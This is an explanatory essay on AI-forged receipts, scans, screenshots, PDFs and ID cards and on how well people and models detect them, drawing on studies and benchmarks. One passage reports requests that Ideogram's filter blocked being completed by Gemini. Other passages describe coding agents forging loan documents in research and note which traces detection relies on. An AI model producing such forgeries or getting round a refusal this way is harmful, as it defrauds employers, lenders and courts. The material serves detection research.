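# AI-generated forgeries of documents, screenshots and logs: which records can an overseer still trust?

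## Why were images, scans, screenshots and logs ever trusted as evidence?

An AI-generated forgery of a record is a document, image, screenshot or log that a generative model has made or altered so that it falsely appears genuine. Such forgeries matter because auditors, lenders, courts and employers have to use whatever records reach them to judge events they did not see. So do the people who supervise AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves).

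An employee returns from a trip and uploads a phone photograph of a restaurant receipt for $84. An expense clerk who was not at the dinner has to decide whether the company should pay. The clerk is an overseer, meaning a person or institution that must use records to judge events it did not observe. The employee is the supplier, who hands over the record and may gain if the overseer believes it. The photograph is the record, meaning any document, image, screenshot or log that someone offers as evidence that something happened. An AI agent that hands in a log of its own work is also a supplier.

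The clerk could check more than the picture. In *Expenses fraud* (2025), an article from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, the lawyer Esther Phillips suggests comparing receipts with employees' diaries and past claims, and adds that checkers need time to do this. When they don't have time, they rely on the picture alone. For a long time that was fairly sensible, for reasons that differ by type of record.

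### What made each kind of record credible

People trusted photographs because the scene itself caused the image. *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, by Cohen and Meskin, starts from the philosopher Kendall Walton's observation that if your ancestor had smiled instead of frowning, her photograph would have looked different, whatever the photographer believed about her mood, whereas a painter can paint a smile that was never there. Cohen and Meskin compare photographs to thermometers. A thermometer carries information about a room because a reading of 72°F makes it much more probable that the room is at 72°F than any other reading would, and a photograph carries this sort of information about how things looked. Photographs also catch details that nobody chose to include, which is why, as Abell observes, eBay buyers check them closely for flaws that a drawing would leave out.

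Courts also began to trust photographs early, though with some hesitation. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) recounts an 1882 murder case in which the Supreme Court of Georgia admitted a photograph of the victim's cut throat. The judges could not conceive of "a more impartial and truthful witness than the sun" and called the picture a "dumb witness". A year earlier, New York's highest court had been more cautious. It treated photographs like painted portraits, which were useful if a human witness vouched for the likeness and open to doubt like any other proof.

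American law still reflects both attitudes. A photograph only illustrates what a witness says under the "pictorial testimony" approach, but the "silent witness" approach treats it as evidence in its own right if someone can explain why the system that made it is reliable. In a 1976 bank robbery case, the camera started only after the staff were locked in the vault, so no teller could confirm what the film showed. The court accepted the film because witnesses described how it was loaded, what triggered the camera, and who had held the film afterwards.

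A scan's credibility comes from the paper original. Somebody had to have a sheet with the right print, layout and perhaps a signature or stamp, and the sheet usually showed signs of use. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) lists creases, warping and crooked alignment among the ordinary imperfections of thermal-printed receipts. A forger working on paper had to reproduce such marks or explain their absence. But an overseer who receives only a scan can't feel the paper or hold it up to the light.

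Trust in screenshots rested on a weaker assumption than trust in photographs or scans, which record a physical scene or a sheet of paper. People assumed that somebody must have had a screen open to capture it, so the message or bank balance it showed must have been there. They rely on this when they take screenshots of things they expect to disappear. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2026) describes a post from the British royal family's account that got the name of Princess Eugenie's fiancé wrong. The account deleted the post and published a corrected one, but readers had already captured the first, so the account no longer held the only copy.

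That custody is also the weak point. *Categorizing Social Media Screenshots for Identifying Author Misattribution* (2024) notes that a shared screenshot has no link back to the original post against which a reader could check it. According to *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015), years before generative AI, Twitter did not accept screenshots as evidence of harassment because anyone could have manipulated the image, whereas a post's web address led reviewers to the post itself. But harassers could post an insult and then delete it, leaving the victim with only a screenshot.

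A log is a file in which software writes a line for each event, typically with the time: a door opened, a user signed in, a payment went through. Nobody decides line by line what to include, and there may be thousands of lines. Someone who wants to hide or invent an event therefore has to keep the surrounding lines consistent, and often other machines' logs too. American courts treat such output much as they treat the bank's camera. Lawyers may authenticate it with evidence that the process or system gives accurate results. *Practical Considerations When Using New Evidence Rule 902(13)* (Levy and Haried, 2019) discusses a rule under which a certification can provide that evidence. The law firm Jenner & Block advises attorneys to ask whether an electronic source is secure, who has the passwords, and whether anyone has broken in. These questions about access matter because many logs are plain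 text files that anyone with permission to write to them can change in a text editor.

### Forgery before generative AI

It was always possible to fake these records. By the 1850s exhibitions were showing retouched photographs, and in the 1860s William Mumler sold portraits that appeared to show dead relatives hovering over the sitter. Diamantis and colleagues report that experienced photographers watched him work in his studio and could not find the trick. *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) quotes a New York newspaper from 1869: "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1871 the Paris photographer Eugène Appert faked pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government. He photographed the streets after the Commune fell, posed actors separately, put the heads of real Communards on the actors' bodies,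 and painted over the joins. The prints and postcards sold widely.

Computers made forgery easier long before they could generate a picture from a description. An Australian fraudster, Dimitri De Angelis, raised more than 7 million dollars from ten investors over five years, partly by sending them doctored photographs of himself with Bill Clinton, Bill Gates and Pope John Paul II. Forged receipts were also familiar, although according to heise online's *AI Tools Fuel Expense Fraud*, making one used to take some knowledge of image editing or a paid service. Template sites such as TweetGen let people fake social media posts without any skill.

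The evidence suggests that overseers could not rely on their own eyes to catch forgeries. *Humans Are Easily Fooled by Digital Images* (Schetinger, Oliveira and colleagues, 2015) reports a test in which people judged 177 photographs, 97 of which had been conventionally edited by erasing something, copying it within the picture or pasting it in from another one. Participants knew they were looking for forgeries, and a forged image counted as detected only if they clicked on a valid sign of the edit. Across 17,208 answers, they detected 46.5% of the forged images and wrongly called 29% of the untouched ones forged. Without the clicking requirement, the first figure rises to about 63%, which is still poor for people who had been warned, and a clerk glancing at receipts between other tasks would probably have done worse.

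These records were protected mostly by the skill and time a forgery took and by the risk of exposure, which grew with every detail the forger had to get right. A lawsuit from just before the current generation of AI tools illustrates that risk. A woman named Rossbach sued her employer, Montefiore Medical Center, for sexual harassment and retaliatory dismissal, and produced a plausible-looking image of incriminating text messages. But iPhones display its version of the "heart eyes" emoji only from operating system 13 on, and the iPhone 5 at issue could not run that system, as the judge explained in a passage quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Plaintiff's Fabrication of Emoji and Text Evidence Leads to Case Dismissal* (2021). The Ohio Employer Law Blog (2023) also reports that the fonts and icons were wrong for an iPhone, that the file lacked a photograph's metadata, and that the picture showed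 no cracks in the screen, which contradicted her account of how she had made it. The court dismissed the case and imposed $157,026.27 in sanctions.

Exposing the forgery took an expert, an evidentiary hearing and an opponent with a strong motive to look. No company would go to that effort over an $84 dinner, so trust in small expense claims depended more on forgery being tedious to do.

Philosophers disagree about how much of the old trust the technology itself deserved. Rini's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) treats recordings as an independent check on what people say. After President Kennedy's assassination, ear-witnesses disagreed about where the shots had come from, and Abraham Zapruder's film let investigators settle on one account. Rini thinks it matters even more that people speak more carefully when a recording might contradict them. Habgood-Coote, drawing on the philosopher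 Dominic Lopes, replies that viewers always depended on a social practice. On this view, the technology never made manipulation hard, and people could believe news photographs because photographers regarded manipulation as unprofessional and punished it.

The history of newspapers supports Habgood-Coote's argument. American papers moved from routine retouching in the 1880s to a professional taboo on faking, and changes in the camera do not explain that shift. The argument applies less well to the expense clerk, because employees who photograph receipts belong to no profession with standards for making images. Conscience, the effort of forging a receipt, and the risk of dismissal presumably restrained dishonest employees. Of these, generative AI most directly removes the effort.

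### Unaltered, from the claimed source, and true

When people ask whether a record is "real", they may mean three different things, and the answers can come apart.

One question is whether the record is unaltered, meaning that nobody has changed it since it was made. An unaltered record can still be false. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) describes how a user can edit the code of a web page in a desktop browser and then take a screenshot. The image file is unaltered, but the message it shows never existed. Some moderators of online communities therefore ask for a screen recording in which the user reloads the page halfway through, which would erase such an edit.

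Reloading doesn't verify a record's origin, meaning whether it came from its supposed source. Most platforms show only a name and a picture beside a message, so a malicious user can set up a lookalike account and hold a conversation with it. A recording of that conversation accurately shows what was on the screen, even though the person being impersonated took no part. Courts face the same problem. In *United States v. Zhyltsou*, a federal appeals court vacated a conviction because prosecutors had told the jury that the defendant created a Russian social media page but had not properly shown that it was his.

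An unaltered, correctly attributed record can still be false. Zaki and colleagues give the example of the television presenter Yalda Hakim, who posted incorrect information about the death of Queen Elizabeth, then apologised and deleted the post. An authentic screenshot of that post would still mislead anyone who relied on its content. Lawyers make the same distinction when they treat authentication and hearsay as separate issues, as *What Every Judge and Lawyer Needs to Know About Electronic Evidence* does. Authentication concerns whether an item is what its proponent says it is. Hearsay rules govern the use of an out-of-court statement to prove that what it asserts is true.

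The clerk's receipt can fail at any of these points. The employee may have changed $34 to $84, made up a receipt the restaurant never issued, or submitted a real $84 receipt that the restaurant issued to somebody else.

### How to measure a record and a detector

How much a record should move an overseer depends on its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the record would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

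$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

Suppose that 90 of every 100 employees who paid for a business dinner can produce a matching receipt, and that 3 of every 100 who did not pay would also produce one. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.03 = 30. An overseer multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so odds of 4 to 1 that the claim is honest become 120 to 1. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. Forgery used to take skill, time and risk, which kept the number of false claimants with a matching receipt low, at 3 in every 100 in this example rather than 30.

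Judging a detector, whether a person or a program, requires two figures. Its hit rate is the share of forgeries it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of genuine records it flags. Neither is enough alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect hit rate. Tan and colleagues asked 136 people without forensic training to separate real evidence photographs from AI-generated ones. On receipts and lists, the participants flagged 70.9% of the synthetic images and 51.3% of the genuine ones. Among 1,000 receipts with 10 forgeries, reviewers with those rates would flag about 7 forgeries and 508 genuine receipts. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio of a flag, here about 1.4, so a reviewer's suspicion should only slightly raise the clerk's estimate that a receipt is forged.

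Both rates depend on how strict the detector is. A reviewer who flags only blatant cases will raise fewer false alarms but miss more forgeries. To compare detectors regardless of strictness, researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve"). The detector gives every record a suspicion score, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen forgery scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine record. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When Tan and colleagues turned each verdict and its stated confidence into such a score, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an AUC of 0.81 for telling synthetic images from real ones, against 0.69 for people. But an AUC alone is not enough to work out how many forgeries a detector will miss. The same model's plain verdicts flagged only 58% of the synthetic images, with no false alarms on the 200 real ones.

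## What can current AI systems forge, and what do they still get wrong?

AI systems can now forge records in three ways. A model can generate a complete picture of a record from a description, or replace one small region of a genuine picture. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs to carry out a task, can alter the text inside a genuine PDF. These methods leave different traces, so a check that detects one may miss another.

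### Three ways to make a false record

An employee who wants to claim $84 for a dinner can generate the entire picture of a receipt, including the paper, the print and the table top, without starting from a real one. Because the picture isn't an edited photo, it has no seam between true and false pixels, and there is no original for an overseer to find and compare. But it also lacks the noise that a camera's sensor leaves, and the generator may leave statistical patterns across the whole image. Those patterns are getting fainter. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), a paper on detecting fake images, describes the output of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 as having cleaner textures and fewer low-level artefacts than that of earlier generators.

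Some companies deliberately add traces to the images their models generate. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists origin metadata and an invisible watermark. The model makes up any detail the forger doesn't supply, so the number on a forged restaurant receipt, for example, will probably not match any sale in the restaurant's till.

Inpainting changes only part of a genuine photograph or scan, using a model to generate new pixels that match the surrounding print and paper. In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made 4,061 forgeries this way from public collections of receipts and forms in nine languages, changing one numeric field in each. The altered region typically covered 0.9% of the picture, and each edit took less than a second and cost about one cent. Photoshop edits tend to leave compression seams or repeated patterns from copying parts of the picture, but Wu and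 colleagues saw no obvious signs of either in their forgeries. Because the creases, merchant and receipt number are all real, the merchant would confirm that it issued the receipt, and a clerk would have to ask about the amount to discover the change.

A forger can use a model to replace a small patch of an otherwise authentic picture. *TGIF2*, by Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, reports that forensic software can locate such a patch when the rest of the image is untouched, but struggles when the model has regenerated the entire picture around the edit. To hide where the edit is, a forger therefore has to regenerate the whole picture, which other software can recognise as synthetic, although it can't tell which part changed.

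Many bank statements and payslips arrive as native PDFs, which store characters, fonts and positions instead of a picture of the page. If someone changes the stored name, the PDF viewer draws the new name in the bank's font. The edit involves no generated pixels, so a program that searches for them can't detect it.

*Agents That Edit Documents*, a September 2026 study, showed that coding agents can carry out requested edits on real financial PDFs. Several of the same researchers then used agents to forge whole loan applications, which they describe in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026). They started from 47 genuine documents that one of them had downloaded from 12 banks, brokerages, card issuers, employers and payroll providers. Using an in-house editing tool, the agents replaced his identity with those of three fictitious applicants.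 They kept the issuers' fonts and layouts and left every amount, date and balance unchanged. Some edits failed, but the team produced 134 forged files out of a possible 141. The researchers work for Scam.ai, which sells fraud detection and so benefits if the threat looks serious, but counts this simple leave little room for exaggeration.

An edited PDF can look perfect and still carry traces inside the file. Millet, Valade and colleagues (2026) note in *Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection* that edits made with free online tools often leave nothing visible on screen, so their software inspects the file's metadata, structure and fonts, and anything laid over the original page. An edit may introduce a font the issuer never uses, record the name of a different program, add a modification date, or append a revision after the original content. Some forgeries in *TrustPaper for forged PDF with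 Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) leave such traces, but in others the forgers restored the original metadata. An appended revision is weak evidence by itself, because some issuers add one when they sign a document.

### Why legible text was the barrier

Before 2025, whole-image generation was of little use for forging records because image models could not render text reliably. According to Futurism, words in generated pictures "tended to come out looking like gobbledygook", and even the legible ones had misspellings and formatting errors. Viewers may miss a slightly wrong face in a crowd, but a receipt is almost all text, and a single line of invented letters exposes the forgery. A forged receipt needs a shop name, an address, a dozen items and their prices, all spelled correctly and lined up in columns.

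OpenAI removed much of this barrier on March 25, 2025, when it built an image generator into GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT. *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (OpenAI, 2025) presents accurate text as a main advance and says the company trained the model on online images and text together. The model could also handle 10 to 20 different objects in a scene, while other systems struggled with five to eight, and users could correct a picture by asking for changes in conversation.

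People soon used ChatGPT's image model to forge documents. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* includes a receipt from an invented "Decoder Bar" with itemised food and drink, tax and a total. The receipt appears to have been photographed on a surface, with shadows and creases. The journalists also produced a medical note for their editorial bot. A user of the social network X had posted convincing forgeries of bank transfers, flight cancellations and university degrees.

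OpenAI released GPT-Image-2 in April 2026 as part of ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) lists dense text among the improvements and describes a "thinking mode" that can reason, search the web and produce several images from one request. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That’s Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026) adds that the model can render text in multiple languages. Web search could matter as much as the lettering, because a convincing record has to match outside facts, such as the address of a real bank branch.

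Two benchmarks suggest how much OpenAI's image models improved between GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-2. Wu and colleagues compared seven inpainting tools for their February 2026 benchmark and rejected GPT-Image-1, which sometimes produced the right digits but made them the wrong size, too bold and blurred. Among the other rejected tools, one drew plausible digits with the wrong value and another sometimes painted the user's instructions into the document. Scam AI's list of datasets includes a second version of the benchmark, which consists of 3,066 forgeries inpainted with GPT-Image-2. *SYNCRED-BENCH* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of fabricated notices, receipts and screenshots, used GPT-Image-2 for every image because the researchers found no other model that could reliably produce such layouts.

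OpenAI may have lost its lead. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026), published in August, reports clear progress in rendering text by GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. It covers pictures that the models generated directly, reconstructed from a reference image, or edited in part. OpenAI has since released ChatGPT Images 2.5, which adds templates. The company says the new version edits pictures more consistently and keeps more of the original's details. That probably makes altered records more convincing, since damage to the surrounding print has been a common sign of an edit.

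### Credible form and credible circulation

Correct text and layout are only part of what makes a record convincing. Yang and colleagues distinguish "credible form", the look of an official or professional source, from "credible circulation", the marks a genuine record picks up as people scan, photograph and forward it. Examples of credible form include the letterhead of a notice, the columns of a receipt, and the bubbles and time stamps of a chat window. The benchmark covers seven styles.

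| Style | Marks in the picture | History they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Clean rendering | Sharp type, intact margins | Someone took a direct screenshot |
| Scanned copy | Page borders, shadows, slight skew | Someone put paper in a scanner |
| Camera copy | Curved paper, uneven light, background objects | Someone photographed a sheet of paper |
| Fax copy | Noise, blurred text, banding | An office faxed or copied it, perhaps repeatedly |
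| Screen photograph | Glare, reflections, the edge of the screen | Someone pointed a phone at a monitor |
| Cropped view | Missing margins, cut-off headers | Someone cut it from a larger image |
| Online compression | Pixelation, lost sharpness | People reposted it |

Imitated wear is convincing because creases and skew used to be evidence of a paper original. A generator can now add them with no extra effort, so an expense clerk can learn almost nothing from them. Yang and colleagues show this inference failing on a fabricated notice postponing an exam. A multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, judged the notice real and cited its "paper texture typical of a real printed notice".

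Wear also helps a forger hide mistakes. Blur obscures badly drawn letters, and a crop removes a header that might have been wrong. A reviewer who notices that something is missing can attribute it to the scanner or the messaging app.

It is less clear how much difference this makes in practice. The 15 multimodal models that Yang and colleagues tested recognised on average 34% of the clean renderings as AI-generated and only 18% of the images made to look like photographs of a screen. But they did no worse on imitation scans, photographed paper and faxes combined than on clean renderings, and dedicated detection programs did better on the screen photographs. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often a first attempt at a forgery succeeds, because the researchers discarded images with unreadable claims or the wrong kind of wear.

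### Records that contradict themselves

Generators are better at making a record look right than at making its contents consistent. Suppose the employee's genuine receipt lists dishes for $14 and $20 and a total of $34, and he has a model change the total to $84. The new digits may look just like the old ones, but the dishes still add up to $34. Every forgery in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues could have this flaw, because each changes only one field. In one example, "2019/2020" on a form became "2319/2920", which blends into the page but makes no sense.

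Pictures that a model generates whole can also contain wrong sums, which gives reviewers something to check. I would expect this flaw to fade.

A system that can reason and use tools before it draws can add up a column of prices. But a forger who inpaints one number on a receipt also has to notice which other numbers depend on it.

Sets of documents are harder to keep consistent because the same facts recur in many places. Three loan reviewers wrote judgements on 132 of the PDFs that Ren and colleagues forged. Identifiers disagreed within 23 of those files, for example when a savings statement gave one account number in its summary and another in its details. Another 78 disagreed only with other documents in the same application, such as tax forms with different taxpayer numbers for one person. The team's checks found no contradiction in the remaining 31. The original holder's name also remained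 in the bookmarks of some pay stubs and in two filenames. The researchers knew about the mismatches and left them in, and the reviewers reported few of them.

Agents show the same weakness in honest work. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary document tasks, finds that agents often make edits that look plausible locally but lose track of the whole document. In one case, an agent edited a PDF's pages and left outdated or misplaced parts in the final file. Agents also damaged structures that a reader may never see, including bookmarks and formulas.

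These errors come from failing to keep details consistent, and a patient forger can correct them. Ren and colleagues point out that using the same replacement for each identifier throughout would have removed the clues their reviewers found. They did not test such a package, and they did not alter any amounts, which would have required keeping sums and running balances consistent too. So although a contradiction is good evidence that something is wrong, a consistent set of documents may still be the work of a careful forger.

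### Are forged identity documents an overestimated risk?

Identity documents are harder to forge because they are designed to resist copying. A card may carry microtext (print so small that it looks like a line), fine patterns behind the portrait, a laser-engraved photograph and a hologram. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) tested whether publicly available image models could reproduce such features, and concluded that the risk of their achieving "forensic-level authenticity may be overestimated".

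He first asked models to generate cards from scratch. They produced pseudo-text, cartoonish faces and cards that looked too pristine, and several put bears on Californian driving licences. He then gave ten models a clean template to place in a realistic scene, such as on a wooden table. They smoothed the security patterns, deformed letters and got the card's size wrong. When he had models replace a portrait, they also altered the card outside the region he had marked, often making microtext there unreadable. Portraits that should have looked engraved resembled greyscale digital photographs.

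This is a qualitative study by one examiner, and it gives examples instead of success rates. Some of the test objects were plastic cards to which he had applied a generic hologram by hand. The study appeared in January 2026, three months before GPT-Image-2.

Later generators have overcome some of the failures Vinogradov lists. The images in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues have readable text and convincing wear, although they show receipts, certificates and notices instead of identity cards. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, a survey by Das, Kumar and Ramachandra (2026), still finds unstable lettering when models edit text in non-Latin scripts. None of this work shows that a newer model can reproduce microtext or engraving well enough to survive close inspection, so Vinogradov's narrow claim still looks right.

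The practical risk depends on how closely anyone inspects the document. Vinogradov warns that blur, compression and low resolution hide the details experts rely on, and that some verification systems seem to check little beyond general appearance. The underground site OnlyFake, for example, sold pictures of fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each, and Das and colleagues report that they could pass identity checks on major platforms. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 documents.

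Das and colleagues call OnlyFake's documents AI-generated, but Vinogradov suspects that the site mostly filled in ready-made templates and used AI for supporting work such as portraits and blending. If he is right, forgers could pass remote checks even without a model that reproduces security features.

An officer who holds a card can tilt it, feel it and put it under ultraviolet light. If the document has a chip, the officer can also use a chip reader to check it cryptographically, and no picture can pass that check. Das and colleagues note that reading a chip needs special equipment and doesn't suit many remote checks. The risk from image generators may well be overestimated for in-person inspection, but a website that accepts a single compressed photograph has much less protection.

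### What refusals and filters stop

Companies that run image generators try to block some requests. OpenAI says it checks the request before generation, any text or images the user supplies, and the finished picture. In a test with prompts designed to break its rules, Images 2.0 produced 685 forbidden pictures, and the checks missed 27 of them, or 4%. Thinking mode produced forbidden pictures less often, but the checks missed 58 of 464, or 12.5%. OpenAI reports that in a similar test of Images 2.5, about 1.1% of adversarial prompts to one of its two models produced a forbidden picture that the checks would have missed.

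An overseer can learn little about forged records from these figures. OpenAI breaks down the results for Images 2.5 by categories such as sexual content, hate, extremism and self-harm. One broad category covers violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, but OpenAI gives no separate result for forged documents. Forgery is also hard to filter, because a fake receipt made for an expense claim can look exactly like one made for a training course or a film.

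Wu and colleagues incidentally tested a filter when Ideogram, one of their two tools, flagged 83 requests, about one in six of those it received. Most involved receipts with real Malaysian business addresses and registration numbers, or forms with government content. Every request in the project asked for a falsified value, so the filter apparently reacted to the documents' contents rather than to the forgery. The researchers then sent the 81 distinct blocked requests to Google's Gemini, which completed all of them.

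A forger can also avoid a company's filters by running an open-source model on a private computer. *Detect Any AI Counterfeited Text Image* (2026) includes forgeries from open-source models as well as closed ones, commercial software and mobile apps. However, the two Stable Diffusion models that Wu and colleagues tried produced garbled or unreadable text. Filters on the best commercial generators therefore still hinder forgers, as long as the freely available models remain worse at rendering text.

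Image filters don't protect against a coding agent that edits a PDF, because the agent doesn't use an image generator. The agent's developer would have to recognise the request as fraudulent, but replacing a name and address in a document is also ordinary office work.

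## Can people tell an AI-forged record from a genuine one?

People who judge records by appearance catch many forgeries from weaker image generators, but they do little or no better than guessing on forgeries from the strongest ones. Checking a record for internal contradictions works better, although reviewers often miss contradictions that are clearly visible.

### Judging by eye

Tan and colleagues started with 200 real photographs typical of consumer and insurance disputes, 20 in each of ten categories such as car damage, spoiled food, deliveries and receipts. GPT-4o wrote a detailed description of each one, and six image generators used the descriptions to make 1,200 synthetic versions. The researchers didn't select the most convincing pictures. Each of their 136 participants saw 20 images on a website, half of them real, and could answer "unsure".

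Participants gave a definite answer about 95% of the time, and 64.8% of those answers were right. How well they did depended heavily on the generator, and the same was true of four multimodal models that judged the same images.

| Source of the images | Share flagged by people | Average share flagged by the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
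| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |
| Real photographs | 35.8% | 0% |

People could tell images made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max from real photographs, but only slightly. They flagged close to half of each model's images and 35.8% of the real photographs. Tan and colleagues call the human results for these two models indistinguishable from chance, but that is true only of the hit rates. For Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.485 / 0.358, or about 1.4, which is as weak as it was for receipts.

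Participants had some sense of when they were right. When they reported the highest level of confidence, they were correct 82% of the time. Slower answers were less accurate. Accuracy was 72.0% among the fastest fifth of answers, which took about 12 seconds each, and 60.6% among the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes each. Presumably people spent longer on the images they couldn't decide about.

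The test was easier than an expense clerk's work in one way and harder in others. Participants knew that some images might be AI-generated, and a clerk usually gets no such warning. But participants couldn't zoom in, and they had no case file or other evidence to compare with the picture. Newer generators have also come out since Tan and colleagues chose theirs. *Can Image Generators Hold a Scene Together When Space Is Broken Apart?* (2026) tests two of them, GPT Image 2.6 and Nano Banana 2.1. People would probably do worse at spotting images from these.

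An edit to a genuine document is even harder to spot. *When the Forger Is the Judge* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-Image-2 repainted a small region of each of more than 3,000 receipts and business forms. The edits targeted fields such as totals, dates and transaction numbers, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*. People saw a forged document and a genuine one side by side and picked the forgery 50.1% of the time.

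This score is no better than chance. Being generally suspicious or trusting doesn't help someone choose between two pictures, so the result measures only whether they can see a difference. The task was also easier than a clerk's, because participants knew that exactly one of the two was forged. Adding up the items couldn't expose a changed date, but it could expose a changed total. A score this close to a half suggests that few participants did so.

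Software did little better. Two forensic programs, TruFor and DocTamper, scored 0.599 and 0.585, where guessing scores 0.5, though ChannelNews reports that such tools remain accurate on traditional cut-and-paste edits. The model that generated the fakes scored 0.532 at detecting them and classified nearly 85% of them as genuine. It did worse with more detailed instructions, because it then made up reasons for its classifications.

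That study and two others discussed below, on generated receipts and on loan documents, come from an overlapping group of researchers tied to Scam AI, the fraud-detection company. Their findings therefore deserve some caution, but Tan and colleagues, who work at university law faculties, found much the same weakness. So did Yang and colleagues, whose 20 student reviewers flagged 60.2% of fabricated notices, receipts and screenshots but also flagged 35.8% of genuine images.

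### Suspicious people and trusting models

Tan and colleagues tested four multimodal models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B. In 800 judgements of real photographs, the models classified every photograph as real. They also classified as real most of the forgeries from generators whose images were harder to detect. Tan and colleagues suspect that training discourages models from calling real images fake, and that they therefore need unusually strong evidence to call any image fake.

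A flag from one of these models is therefore much stronger evidence than a flag from a person, but it isn't proof. Even with no errors on 200 real images, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.5%, which would produce about 15 false flags in 990 genuine receipts. The absence of a flag is very weak evidence that a picture is real, at least when it could have come from one of the best generators.

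Asking several models doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to miss the same images. None of the four models caught 38.8% of the synthetic pictures, whereas four independent detectors with the same average hit rate would all have missed only about 10%. The models' stated confidence was misleading too. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence level 5 but only 29% of the time at level 7, the maximum. Tan and colleagues also tried three programs built to detect generated images, and the best flagged 9.2% of the synthetic pictures.

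The written explanations help show why people and models err in opposite directions. When GPT-5.1 called an image real, 96% of its explanations were stock remarks, for instance that the textures looked natural or that there were no AI artefacts. People more often pointed to something specific, but on receipts this worked against them. Participants who wrongly rejected genuine receipts cited creases that didn't join up, paper that wasn't a clean rectangle, and crooked text, all of which are ordinary on a till receipt. Telling reviewers to look harder for oddities would probably make them reject even more genuine receipts.

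People also used everyday knowledge, which the models almost never cited. One synthetic picture showed burnt toast on a plate beside freshly diced tomatoes. A participant judged it fake, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt toast that way. All four models called the picture real, with confidence of 6 or 7 out of 7.

People and models make different errors, so they can correct each other to some extent. Most people were right and most models wrong on 18.8% of the images, and the reverse was true on 10.4%. Both majorities were wrong on another 15.2%, so even a perfect way of combining their verdicts would misjudge those images.

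### Receipts that don't add up

The participant who rejected the burnt toast was checking whether the scene made sense. Receipts can be checked more exactly, because their numbers have to add up. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five multimodal models on 935 generated receipts and 300 genuine ones. GPT-4o wrote the text of each fake receipt, with items, tax and a total, and GPT-Image-1 rendered it as a photograph of crumpled paper.

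Thirty people rated about 100 receipts each for typography, layout, visible flaws and overall realism. Genuine receipts averaged 4.47 out of 5 for realism and generated ones 2.60, a bigger gap than in any of the models' ratings. The researchers counted a realism score of 3 or lower as flagging a receipt as fake, a cut-off they had fixed in advance, and compared these flags with the models' direct verdicts. They never asked the people themselves whether a receipt was fake.

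| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 35 |
| People (inferred from ratings) | 77.0% | 12.0% | 6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 9 |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 7 |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 1.1 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of the two best models mainly to checking arithmetic. Claude flagged an incorrect total in 97.2% of the generated receipts, and Gemini did so in 85.9%.

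Zhang and colleagues asked people only about the appearance of the receipts, and people typically spent 14 seconds on each one. The models' instructions included checking the sum, the tax and the rounding, which a clerk with a calculator could also do. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people are bad at checking sums.

It is also unclear how many of the sums were really wrong, because the percentages come from the models' own reports, with no independent count to check them against. Grok reported wrong sums in 96% of the generated receipts, but it also labelled nine in ten genuine receipts AI-generated, so its reports are weak evidence. LLaMA reported wrong sums in only 10%. Claude and Gemini rarely flagged genuine receipts, which makes their reports more believable.

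Zhang and colleagues expect this clue to become less useful as generators improve. To estimate how well the models would do without it, they kept only those detections where the model had also given the picture a very low realism score or found a factual problem, such as an implausible address. Claude's F1, which combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.975 to 0.918, and Gemini's fell to 0.840. Three quarters of the receipts were fake, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.862, which is higher than Gemini's score and not far below Claude's. Some of the remaining clues were also easy to fix, such as placeholder addresses in "Anytown, USA".

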